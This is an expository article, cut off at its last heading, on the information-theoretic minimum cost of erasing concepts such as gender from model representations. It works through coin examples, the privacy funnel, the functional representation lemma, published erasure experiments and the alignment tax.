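# Measuring the capability cost of removing concepts from model representations

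## Removing a concept, and what counts as its cost

Concept erasure removes a chosen property, such as an author's gender, from the numbers an AI model computes when it processes an input. Developers use it, for example, to keep gender out of automated hiring decisions. Related techniques remove whole bodies of knowledge, such as instructions for making weapons, from the model itself. Any of these removals can also make the model worse at things its users still want it to do. Researchers study this loss with theorems, which establish the minimum loss that any method must cause, and with experiments, which measure the loss that particular methods caused.

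A common test case is the dataset introduced by *Bias in Bios* (2019), in which a classifier predicts a person's occupation from a short professional biography with its first sentence removed. One sample text mentions a degree, weight loss surgery and patient support, and the right answer is "nurse". BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each biography into 768 numbers, and a simple classifier predicts the occupation from them. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), this classifier was right 76.93% of the time on the original numbers and 74.19% of the time after gender was removed.

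Erasing gender can limit how accurately occupation can be predicted, because some occupations in the data are heavily male or heavily female. *TaCo* (2023) calculates that anyone who knows only the occupation can guess the gender with at least 62% accuracy. A representation that revealed every occupation perfectly would therefore reveal gender at least that often, so pushing gender accuracy below 62% rules out perfect accuracy on occupations. This argument does not settle whether the 2.7-point loss was necessary for a classifier that was already wrong on nearly a quarter of the biographies.

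### Representations, concepts and probes

A neural network turns each input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. X is the representation of a randomly chosen input. The concept, A, is a label that goes with each input, here male or female. The task, Y, is what a user still wants to predict, here the occupation. An erasure function takes X and returns an erased representation, Z, possibly using randomness. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), the function receives only X, not A, so it also works on new inputs without a recorded label.

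A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a representation. A probe for A measures leakage, the information about the concept that survives in Z, and a probe for Y measures how useful Z still is. Chance level for leakage is the share of the largest group. In the version of the biographies used in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), 53.7% are labeled "male", so a probe that always predicts "male" is right 53.7% of the time.

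The measurement also depends on how strong the probe is. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train several kinds of nonlinear probe and report the highest accuracy among them. Simai and colleagues use networks with five hidden layers, and warn that the single-layer network common in earlier work would understate leakage and make the erasure method look more effective than it is. Even when a strong probe performs at chance level, this is evidence of erasure but not proof, because a stronger probe might still recover the concept.

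### Three places to intervene

Editing representations leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer puts an erasure function between the model and whatever reads its output. This takes little compute. The longest training run of Simai and colleagues on BERT biographies took about nine minutes on one graphics processor. But the edit hides the concept only from people who receive Z, because anyone who can run the original model can compute X again.

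Unlearning removes knowledge from a model by changing its weights. The developer picks a forget domain (the knowledge to remove) and a retain domain (the knowledge to keep), and the cost is the performance the model loses on the retain domain. Some methods for erasing attributes such as gender also change the weights. Akbari and colleagues distinguish these "fine-tuned" methods from "post-hoc" ones, which edit the representations of a finished model.

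A developer can also leave the material out of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which Ngo and colleagues removed every document that led a language model to assign high probability to certain trigger phrases as the text that followed. Models trained on the remaining documents produced less harmful output but were slightly worse at predicting text in general.

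How an experimenter can measure the cost depends on where they intervene. An experimenter who edits a model's representations can compare the same model with and without the edit, so nothing else differs. One who filters the training data has to train a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison, and any other difference between the two training runs affects the measured cost.

### Entropy and mutual information

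Information theory measures both leakage and loss in bits. The entropy of X is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out its value. It is defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all possible values x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(X|A), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Mutual information, I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about X. It is symmetric, so I(X;A) = I(A;X), and it is zero exactly when X and A are statistically independent.

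If X records the results of two fair coin tosses, its four outcomes are equally likely, so H(X) = 2 bits. If the concept A is the first result, knowing A leaves only the second uncertain, so H(X|A) = 1 bit and I(X;A) = 1 bit. An erasure function whose output Z is just the second result gives I(Z;A) = 0 and I(Z;X) = 1 bit. The only bit lost is the concept itself, so a task that depends only on the second result is unaffected. In the worked example in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, four points fall into two groups of two, and the erasure function maps each group onto the same two outputs. If the points are equally likely, that example has the same structure as this one.

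If the second coin instead matches the first 90% of the time, each coin is still fair on its own, but seeing the second leaves only 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the first, so the two share 0.531 bits. Deleting the first coin no longer erases it, because a probe that copies the second guesses the first correctly 90% of the time. Any Z that gives the second coin exactly also leaks information about the first, so fully erasing the first must reduce performance on a task that depends on the second. Gender and occupation are related in this way, though less strongly.

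### Perfect erasure and guardedness

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines perfect erasure as I(Z;A) = 0. A function that returns the same vector for every input meets this definition but is useless, so the problem also requires maximizing I(Z;X) among the functions that bring I(Z;A) to zero or below some small tolerance.

Much of the practical literature has a more limited goal. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) seeks to prevent any linear predictor from recovering the concept. A linear predictor takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. A representation with this protection is called linearly guarded. One well-known method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. Even this limited protection can degrade other capabilities. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes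 from Neural Representations* (2023) found that INLP made biography embeddings significantly less useful for predicting professions.

Linear guardedness can coexist with total leakage. Code heads as +1 and tails as −1, so that two independent fair coins give the corners of a square, and let the concept be whether the coins match. The matching corners, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the other two. When all groups share the same average, a linear probe trained in the usual way, for example by logistic regression, can do no better than ignore its input. A probe that multiplies the two numbers recovers the concept every time. (A straight line placed by hand still puts three of the four corners on the correct side, so the guarantee concerns the loss that training minimises and does not cover every line one could draw.)

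A representation Z has nonlinear guardedness for a concept A if no probe of any kind can predict A from Z better than chance, that is, if I(Z;A) = 0. Simai and colleagues define "perfect nonlinear guardedness" more strictly, requiring that Z also keep as much information about X as any non-random representation independent of A could.

### The alignment tax

For whole language models, the usual measure of lost capability is the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score on the same tests afterwards. A model that falls from 70 points to 67 has a tax of 3, and a model whose score rises has a negative tax.

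The term originally had a wider meaning. The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety and related subjects, includes extra development time and computing as well as lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a level at which alignment destroys all performance. The entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with separating two responses, being willing to bear the tax and finding ways to reduce it. EA Forum's *alignment tax* traces this distinction to a talk he gave in April 2020.

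Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, applied the idea by comparing the scores of language models of many sizes with and without a prompt. The prompt contained fourteen example conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The paper therefore titles that section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. Changes in the test's formatting affected the scores much more than the prompt did, so it is hard to conclude much from the small drop.

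A few months later Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained the language model GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers. The model became better at following instructions but worse on several public tests, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. When they mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training, the drops in score shrank on every test. The new model scored higher than the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, but still scored lower on translation and two reading tests.

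### Why a measured loss is not a floor

The first set of losses in that experiment was real, but it was specific to one training recipe. Neither this experiment nor the one with prompts was designed to remove a concept, but the same arithmetic and the same difficulty apply to erasure. The unavoidable capability loss at a given level of leakage is the smallest loss over all possible methods, including those nobody has invented. Measuring one method gives a number at or above that minimum, up to sampling error. A floor, meaning a number at or below the minimum, requires an argument that covers every method.

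The biographies show how far the measured loss can exceed the minimum. With accuracy at predicting gender reduced to about 56%, Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, kept roughly 56% accuracy on professions, or 61% when it could use profession labels. The later method of Simai and colleagues kept about 74% without those labels. At least 13 points of the profession accuracy lost with Obliviator were therefore due to the method, not to erasing gender itself.

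Measured costs can also be too low when the erasure is incomplete. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* reports a loss of only 2.7 points, but Akbari and colleagues point out that kernel methods of this type protect only against a specific class of probes, so a full erasure could cause a larger loss.

The trade-off also depends on the model. When Akbari and colleagues moved from BERT to embeddings from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger language model, and used profession labels, they brought gender prediction close to chance with only a mild loss on professions. They conclude that such a trade-off reflects what a specific model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. For safety training, Sun and colleagues list data choice, optimiser settings and benchmark sensitivity among the possible causes of the tax, and they improved the balance of safety and ability by changing the weight-update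 rule.

Part of the cost comes from the data. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, each input has three hidden coordinates, and a parameter sets how strongly the concept depends on the first. Their method held leakage near chance at every setting. The two unrelated coordinates stayed almost perfectly recoverable, while the first became gradually less recoverable as the dependence increased. At the maximum setting, the first coordinate determines the concept, so no method could have fully preserved that coordinate while removing the concept. We can't tell from one method's results how much of the loss at intermediate settings was unavoidable.

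### Yardsticks of cost

Theorems and experiments use different units, and a removal that is cheap in one can be expensive in another.

| Yardstick | What one computes | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | The information about X that Z no longer carries, H(X) − I(Z;X) | Useless bits count as much as useful ones |
| Task accuracy | Accuracy on Y from X minus accuracy on Y from Z | It covers one task and one type of probe |
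| Squared distortion | The average squared distance between X and Z, or between X and its best reconstruction from Z | Large changes can be harmless, and small ones harmful |
| Benchmark points | Test score before minus test score after | Formatting alone can move the score |
| Equivalent training compute | The computing that an ordinary training run would need to match the weakened model, as a share of what the full model used | It requires comparison models at several scales |

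The correlated coins show how far bits and accuracy can diverge. Let Z record only whether the two coins match. This Z is independent of the first coin, so the erasure is perfect, and it keeps 0.469 bits about X. But Z is also independent of the second coin, so a user who has only Z can predict that coin no better than chance. Squared distance can be large even when no information is lost, for example when every number in X is doubled. Experimenters often use it anyway, because mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses bits for its synthetic data, and for real embeddings it reports the squared error of a network trained to reconstruct the originals.

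Equivalent compute is easy to confuse with the compute used by the intervention itself. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days to fine-tune their largest model, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 originally. That percentage measures how much compute the fine-tuning used, not how much ability the model lost.

Human or automated preference judgments can also measure cost. *Who Pays More for Safety* (2026) defines the cost of safety training in a given language as the probability that a judge finds the untrained model's answer more helpful than the safety-trained model's. If the judge must always choose, two equally helpful models score 50%, not zero. To compare languages, the paper subtracts the English figure from the other language's figure. A positive difference means that speakers of that language lose more helpfulness than English speakers do.

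## The least information that must be lost

Information theory gives a lower bound, in bits, on the information lost when a concept is erased. Most of the results come from work on privacy, where a user wants to send data to a company without revealing a private fact that correlates with it.

### The privacy funnel

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) gave the problem its name. A user holds data X that an analyst needs to provide a service. X also contains information about a private fact A, so the user passes X through a possibly random mapping and releases only the result, Z. This is concept erasure if A is a concept and Z is an erased representation.

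The mapping receives X and not A. Information theorists write this as A → X → Z, which means that Z gives no further information about A to anyone who already knows X. The privacy funnel is the least leakage possible when Z must keep at least u bits about X:

L(u) = the minimum of I(Z;A) over all mappings with I(Z;X) ≥ u.

Perfect erasure corresponds to L(u) = 0, and the largest u for which this holds is the most information that can survive it.

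Mutual information is a natural measure of leakage when the analyst assigns a probability to each possible value of A and is penalized by −log₂ of the probability given to the true value. Seeing Z lowers the best average penalty by exactly I(Z;A) bits. Makhdoumi and colleagues also proved that under any other bounded penalty, the analyst's gain is at most a constant times the square root of I(Z;A). For a balanced yes-or-no concept, Fano's inequality, a standard result linking uncertainty to error rates, gives a sharper limit. A leakage of 0.01 bits caps the accuracy of every probe at 55.9%, and 0.1 bits caps it at 68.4%, so a probe can still detect a leakage that looks small in bits.

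L(u) is hard to compute in general because the requirement to keep u bits makes the problem non-convex. An algorithm that improves a mapping step by step can therefore get stuck at one that is only locally best. Makhdoumi and colleagues proposed a greedy algorithm that starts with Z = X and repeatedly merges the two output values whose merger removes the most leakage, as long as Z still keeps u bits.

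They tried it on data from the 1994 US census, treating age and income bracket as private and releasing age, gender and education level. They also ran it in reverse to look for the most harmful mapping at each level of u. The gap between the two curves indicates how much a careless mapping can leak without being any more useful.

### An upper and a lower bound

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, proved that for every u between 0 and H(X),

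max(0, u − H(X|A)) ≤ L(u) ≤ u · I(A;X) / H(X).

The lower bound follows from the chain rule, which lets one split the information that Z carries about A and X together in two ways:

I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X).

The last term is zero, because Z adds no information about A once X is known. Rearranging gives I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|A). The first term on the right is at least u, and the second is at most H(X|A), because Z cannot remove more uncertainty about X than remains once A is known. The leakage I(Z;A) is therefore at least u − H(X|A), and it is never negative.

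The upper bound follows from one mapping, which releases X unchanged with probability u/H(X) and otherwise releases a blank symbol. On average, its output Z keeps u/H(X) × H(X) = u bits and leaks u/H(X) × I(A;X). The minimum over all mappings cannot be higher than this leakage.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, uses both bounds, but its text mistakenly describes the upper one as the minimum leakage when some leakage is allowed. The upper bound is a level that nobody needs to exceed, and a good mapping can leak much less.

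Each bound is exact for some data. For the lower bound, Calmon and colleagues take X to be a pair (A, W), where W is independent of A. Releasing only W keeps H(X|A) bits and leaks nothing about A. Releasing the whole pair some of the time keeps more, and each additional bit kept leaks one bit about A. The leakage therefore equals the lower bound however much information is kept.

For some other data, L(u) equals the upper bound. Let X be a fair coin flip, and let A be a written record of the result that goes missing at random half the time. Any Z has half as much information about A as about X, so L(u) = u/2. The upper bound is also u/2, while the lower bound is zero until u reaches half a bit.

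### The price of perfect erasure

If the erased representation Z contains no information about the concept A, the chain rule gives I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A). The original representation X had H(X) bits, so perfect erasure destroys at least H(X) − H(X|A) = I(X;A) bits, which is the amount of information X contained about the concept. If a developer tolerates ε bits of leakage, Z can keep at most ε more bits of information about X.

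When X fully determines the concept A, I(X;A) equals H(A). The minimum loss is then one bit for a balanced yes-or-no concept, two bits for four equally common categories, and only 0.08 bits for a yes-or-no concept that holds for one input in a hundred.

This minimum does not grow with the size of the representation. If 1,000 biographies have distinct, equally likely representations and 537 are labeled "male", about the share in the dataset described above, then H(X) is 9.97 bits and erasing gender removes at least 0.996 bits, about a tenth of the total. With a million biographies in the same proportions, the minimum loss is about a twentieth. The calculation treats all bits alike, so it does not give the loss on a correlated task such as predicting occupations. The surviving bits may also be in a form that no practical probe can use.

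### When anything useful survives

Perfect erasure can keep at most H(X|A) bits of information about X, and for some data no mapping can keep that much. Take the two coins that match 90% of the time, and let the concept A be the first coin and X be the second coin alone. Then H(X|A) is 0.469 bits, but perfect erasure can keep nothing. If some output were more likely after heads than after tails on the second coin, it would also be more likely when the first coin shows heads, so Z would leak information about the concept. The whole bit is therefore lost, although the bound only guarantees a loss of at least 0.531 bits.

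Calmon and colleagues showed that perfect erasure of a concept A from finite data X can preserve some information about X if and only if there is a non-constant function f(x) whose average is the same for every value of A. To see why such a function is enough, shift f so that this average is zero, and let Z be the result of a coin toss that comes up heads with probability 1/2 + εf(x), where ε is small enough to keep the probability between 0 and 1. For every value of A, the overall chance of heads is exactly 1/2, so Z is independent of A. But the chance varies with x, so Z still carries some information about X.

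A suitable f always exists if X has more possible values than A. It must satisfy one homogeneous linear equation for each value of A, with one unknown for each value of X, and such a system has a solution other than all zeros when it has more unknowns than equations. The average of f over all inputs is then zero too. Representations usually have far more possible values than a concept such as gender, so total loss is usually unnecessary in the finite setting.

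If X has no more values than A, something useful can survive only if the smallest principal inertia component is zero. The principal inertia components are numbers between 0 and 1 that break down the dependence between two variables. The smallest one here is the lowest share of variance that the concept explains in any assignment of numbers to the values of X with mean 0 and variance 1. For the two coins, it is 0.8² = 0.64.

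More data helps even then. Calmon and colleagues found that with n independent copies of X and A, the smallest component falls to its nth power. For ten pairs of coins, that is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.012. For example, a mapping could release only whether the number of heads among the ten second coins is even. This keeps one bit about those coins but leaks just 0.008 bits about the ten first coins, because a single mismatched pair is enough to reverse the answer.

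When the data and the private variable take finitely many values, *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (2017) reduces the search for the best perfectly private mapping to a linear program, which computers can solve reliably. If the two are instead jointly Gaussian (a two-dimensional bell curve) and correlated, a mapping can achieve perfect privacy and still release something useful only if it takes the private variable as input along with the data. A concept measured on a continuous scale could therefore be much harder to erase than a yes-or-no label.

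### Perfect erasure functions

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set out to build mappings that reach the ceiling of H(X|A) bits. They make the following assumptions:

- The erasure function receives X and not A.
- X, Z and A each have finitely many possible values.
- No representation occurs in more than one concept group, so X fixes A.
- X has more possible values than A.

Word embeddings are an example of a finite set, since English has a finite number of words. The assumption about separate groups is stricter because it rules out any sentence whose representation would be the same whether a man or a woman wrote it. *MUtE* (2026), which builds on this framework, defends a similar assumption as an idealization, on the grounds that probes often classify concepts almost perfectly from modern representations.

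The easy case is when the groups are permutations of each other, meaning that their lists of probabilities match after reordering. If one group has two points with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the other must also have one point with probability 0.7 and one with 0.3. The erasure function sends the two likelier points to one output and the two less likely points to another. Each output is then equally likely in both groups, so Z carries no information about the group. Anyone who knows both Z and the group can recover the original point, so H(X|Z,A) = 0, which is exactly the condition for keeping all H(X|A) bits.

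Real data rarely meet this condition. Of the 1,000 equally likely biographies, 537 are in one group and 463 in the other, so no reordering makes the groups match.

For unequal groups, the method picks a common output distribution Q and maps each group onto it separately, using randomness where a point must be split between several outputs. To lose as little information as possible, it uses a minimum-entropy coupling. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution that has those two as its margins, like a table of probabilities with fixed row and column totals. In the coupling with minimum entropy, the row and column are as informative about each other as possible. Finding this coupling is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known for the general case, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum for two distributions.

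To choose Q, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues try each group's own distribution and a candidate found by Bayesian optimization, which tests a small number of options and uses a statistical model to decide what to test next. They call the resulting mappings perfect erasure functions (PEF). Every choice of Q gives perfect erasure, because all groups end up with the same distribution, so the choice affects only how much other information is kept.

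### Unequal groups can reach the ceiling

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that no erasure function can keep H(X|A) bits when the groups are not permutations of each other. A small example contradicts this. Suppose two groups are equally common. Group 0 consists of points a and b, each with probability 0.5 within the group. Group 1 consists of c and d, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Then H(X) is 1.941 bits and H(X|A) is 0.941 bits.

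Each group has a line of length 1, divided in proportion to its probabilities. The cut is at 0.5 for group 0 and at 0.7 for group 1. Making both cuts on a single line produces three segments, of lengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and each segment is a value of Z. Erasing a point means choosing a random position within its own part of its group's line and reporting which of the three segments contains that position.

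| Point | Stretch of the line | Chance of Z = 1 | Chance of Z = 2 | Chance of Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (group 0) | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b (group 0) | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| c (group 1) | 0 to 0.7 | 5/7 | 2/7 | 0 |
| d (group 1) | 0.7 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both groups, Z takes its three values with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so it is independent of the group. Within each group, every value of Z comes from a single point. For example, Z = 2 comes from b in group 0 and from c in group 1. So H(X|Z,A) = 0, which means Z keeps all 0.941 bits and loses only one bit, the minimum possible.

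Other mappings for the same four points do worse, even though they also erase the group perfectly:

| Mapping | Values of Z | Bits kept about X |
|---|---|---|
| Any mapping without randomness | 1 | 0 |
| PEF with group 1's distribution as Q | 2 | 0.639 |
| PEF with group 0's distribution as Q | 2 | 0.698 |
| The three segments | 3 | 0.941 |

The table shows zero because, without randomness, an output can only have probability 0, 0.5 or 1 in group 0, and 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1 in group 1. Only 0 and 1 are possible in both groups, so Z has to be constant. The greedy merging algorithm for the privacy funnel has the same limitation because its final mapping also uses no randomness.

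The three-segment solution also maximizes the formula that PEF uses to score a choice of Q. The loss arises because PEF's candidates for Q are the groups' own distributions, which each have only two values here, and the best Q needs three.

### The functional representation lemma

The construction with cuts works for any finite number of groups with any probabilities. It is a case of the functional representation lemma, which states that for any such X and A there is a variable Z that is independent of A and, together with A, determines X (*Information Spectrum Converse for Minimum Entropy Couplings and Functional Representations*, 2023). *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) gives a stronger version. In erasure, Z is everything about X that the concept A does not determine.

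The lemma does not guarantee a usable erasure function, because producing Z may require access to both X and A. If X determines A, the function can compute A from X. The assumption of separate groups in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* is therefore exactly what is needed for the ceiling to be reachable in every case.

Liu and Wang (2020), in *Robust Privatization with Non-Specific Tasks and the Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoff*, had already used the lemma this way. They proved that when the private feature is a function of X, the least leakage is exactly max(0, u − H(X|A)). Their proof makes no assumptions about the group probabilities. When u is at most H(X|A), which they call the leakage-free threshold, the user releases a Z of the kind the lemma provides. When u is above the threshold, the user sometimes releases X itself.

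In the four-point example, releasing the three-valued Z 44% of the time and the original point 56% of the time keeps 1.5 bits and leaks 0.559 bits. The crude method behind the upper bound leaks 0.773 bits to keep the same amount. The difference is larger when keeping 0.941 bits: the crude method leaks 0.485 bits, while releasing only Z leaks none.

The claim about unequal groups becomes true if the erasure function must be deterministic. Reaching the ceiling requires H(X|Z,A) = 0, so a deterministic function must give each point in a group a different output. Each group's output probabilities are then its point probabilities, possibly in a different order. Perfect erasure requires the output distribution to be the same for every group, so the groups' point probabilities must be permutations of each other.

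This is the argument in the appendix of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, which relies on a lemma for deterministic functions. But the paper's mapping for unequal groups is random, so the proof does not cover it. *MUtE* avoids the problem by defining its erasure function as deterministic. The claim would also hold if Z could take no more values than the smallest group has points.

Simai and colleagues likewise compare only non-random representations when they define perfect nonlinear guardedness. For the four points, a constant output meets their definition even though it keeps no information and a random mapping could keep 0.941 bits. They also give a stricter, sufficient condition, which requires that Z be independent of the concept and that a decoder given Z and the concept reconstruct X exactly. An encoder that meets both requirements keeps H(X|A) bits, but no non-random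 encoder can meet both for these four points.

When the erasure is random, the guarantee covers only one release per input, which is the setting that Calmon and colleagues assume. If someone obtains two independent erasures of the same point and sees both Z = 1 and Z = 2, the point must be c, which reveals its group. Two draws would reveal the group with certainty for 24% of the points in group 0 and 29% of those in group 1. To prevent this, a developer would have to draw Z once for each input and store it. Noise also accounts for 0.545 of the 1.485 bits of entropy in the three-valued Z.

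If X does not determine the concept, the ceiling may not be reachable. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (2026) calls the relation between concept and data "perfectly representable" when one can generate a Z of the kind in the lemma from the data alone. Perfect erasure can keep H(X|A) bits if and only if the relation is perfectly representable, which it is not for the 90% coins.

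Another coin example passes this test. Let the concept A be a fair coin flip, and let X be a record of the result that is missing half the time. Reporting only whether the record is missing reveals nothing about A and keeps one bit of information about X, which is all of H(X|A), even though X does not determine A half the time.

### Experiments with perfect erasure functions

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared PEF with five other methods. INLP and LEACE protect only against linear probes. FaRM and KRaM train neural networks to protect against nonlinear probes as well. DCA is designed to solve the privacy funnel directly.

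The first tests used synthetic data, for which the bounds are known. The researchers drew a finite set of three-dimensional points for each of two groups, assigned probabilities to the points, and sampled 10,000 representations per group. They then trained one classifier to predict the group from Z and another to predict which original point Z came from, and converted the results into bits. PEF's construction proves erasure, which a classifier result of zero bits would not do on its own.

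INLP and LEACE kept much of the information but also leaked a lot about the group, and DCA performed similarly. FaRM and KRaM removed the group information but also a large part of everything else, and their outputs collapsed into a small region of space. PEF erased the group information perfectly in every test. When the groups had equal distributions, either uniform or Gaussian, it also reached the ceiling of H(X|A) bits of retained information, so the extra loss from FaRM and KRaM on those data was entirely due to the methods.

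With unequal groups, PEF fell short of the ceiling, and Bayesian optimization improved it only slightly. The researchers describe the shortfall as expected, but it too came from the method. These data meet the assumption that X determines the concept, so a mapping built from overlapping segments could have reached the ceiling.

The tests on real embeddings do not allow such a clean comparison, because nobody knows their true H(X|A). One test removed gender from GloVe embeddings, an older type of word vector. PEF leaked much less information about gender than all the other methods. It also retained about as much of the original vectors as FaRM, KRaM and DCA, judged by reconstruction error.

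PEF's guarantee is also weaker here. It depends on knowing the probability of each representation, which the researchers had to estimate for real vectors using kernel density estimation, a method that smooths a finite sample into a continuous curve. They suspect that this explains a slight drop in how much PEF retained. The algorithm also assigns outputs only to the set of concept-labeled representations it is given, so the theorem does not by itself show how to erase the concept from new inputs.

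The last test used online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers represented each comment with text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that produces 3,072 numbers per text, and removed information about which religious group the comment concerned (Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim or other). PEF again leaked much less than the other methods while preserving about as much as the nonlinear ones. Bayesian optimization did not improve the results, which the researchers attribute to the large number of dimensions.

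They then predicted toxicity from the erased embeddings. With PEF, the predictions depended much less on religion, and their squared error rose only a little. If the six categories had been equally common and each embedding had determined its category exactly, perfect erasure would have removed at least log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of information. The minimum is lower when some categories are more common than others.

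## The least accuracy that must be lost on a correlated task

Erasing a concept removes at least I(X;A) bits from a representation, but a user with one task may not need any of them. If the task Y is independent of the concept A and the representation determines Y, an erasure function can output Y, and the user loses no accuracy. If Y and A are correlated, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and the minimum loss depends on the correlation.

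### A floor in bits

The chain rule gives an upper limit on what an erased representation Z can reveal about the task:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

The first inequality holds because Z has at least as much information about Y and A together as about Y alone. The last inequality follows in the same way as in the bound on total information. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, prove that this limit holds even when the erasure function receives the true values of A and Y.

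If X determines Y, it contains H(Y) bits about the task. Perfect erasure of A leaves at most H(Y|A) of them, so the loss is at least H(Y) − H(Y|A) = I(Y;A). Tolerating ε bits of leakage about A reduces this lower bound by ε. The bound reaches zero when the leakage equals I(Y;A), which is also the leakage from releasing Y. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* that no Z that keeps all the information about Y can leak less than this.

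The minimum loss is the same for a task that X predicts only imperfectly, as long as X determines A. After perfect erasure, Z can keep at most I(X;Y|A) bits of information about the task, which is I(Y;A) less than the original I(X;Y).

### A worked example

Suppose two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, are equally common, and the label Y is 1 for 90% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. Overall, 70% of labels are 1, so H(Y) is 0.881 bits. The entropy of Y is 0.469 bits within group 0 and 1 bit within group 1, which average to H(Y|A) = 0.735 bits. The difference, I(Y;A), is about 0.147 bits, so perfect erasure of A must destroy at least a sixth of the information about the task.

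The real minimum is higher. Zhao and colleagues prove that when the task and the concept each have two values and X determines both, the least possible loss is exactly d · H(A), where d is the difference between the groups' rates of Y = 1. Here d is 0.4 and H(A) is 1 bit, so the loss is 0.4 bits.

The method of overlapping segments from the four-point example reaches this minimum. Here each group's line is divided between its 1s and its 0s.

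| Segment | Length | Label in group 0 | Label in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Z has the same distribution in both groups, so the erasure is perfect. A user who sees the first or last segment knows Y. In the middle segment, which contains 40% of inputs, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each input has one bit of uncertainty. A user who guesses on those inputs is wrong half the time, which gives an overall accuracy of 80%.

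If the label is 1 for 70% of both groups instead, the two lines are cut at the same point. The middle segment disappears, Z becomes a copy of Y, and the user loses no information or accuracy.

### How close the loss can come to the floor

The gap between 0.147 and 0.4 bits arises because Z and Y together can reveal the group even when neither Z alone nor the erasure function's guarantee is at fault. Anyone who sees the middle segment and later learns that Y was 1 knows that the input came from group 0. In general, Zamani and colleagues show that under perfect erasure the loss exceeds I(Y;A) by exactly

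H(Y|Z,A) + I(Z;A|Y).

The functional representation lemma provides a Z for which the first term is zero. The second term is the information that Z adds about the group once Y is known, which is 0.253 bits in the example. This term is zero when Y determines A, for instance if two of four labels occur only in group 0 and the other two only in group 1. The loss can then equal I(Y;A).

For other data there are two general guarantees. Zamani and colleagues note that a suitable Z never has to lose more than H(A) bits about the task. The strong functional representation lemma gives a limit that depends on the correlation instead. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, proves several versions of this limit, and one of the simplest keeps the loss below

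I(Y;A) + log₂(I(Y;A) + 2) + 1 bits.

In the example this comes to 2.25 bits, which is useless for a task with only 0.881 bits to lose. The lemma is useful when the concept and task have many possible values. Suppose the concept is a text's author, who is one of about a million equally likely people, so H(A) is 20 bits, and the task shares 6 bits with it. Removing the concept then loses at least 6 bits about the task. The first guarantee limits the loss to 20 bits, and Li's limits it to less than 10. The original version, in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, limits it to 12.8. Some excess is unavoidable in general, because for some data the loss exceeds I(Y;A) by at least log₂(I(Y;A) + 1) − 1 bits.

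These guarantees assume that the erasure function takes both A and Y as input, or can compute them from X. Otherwise, perfect erasure can make a representation useless. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* that when perfect erasure requires removing all information about X, as with the coins that match 90% of the time, a Z computed from X alone has no information about any task.

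### What a little leakage buys

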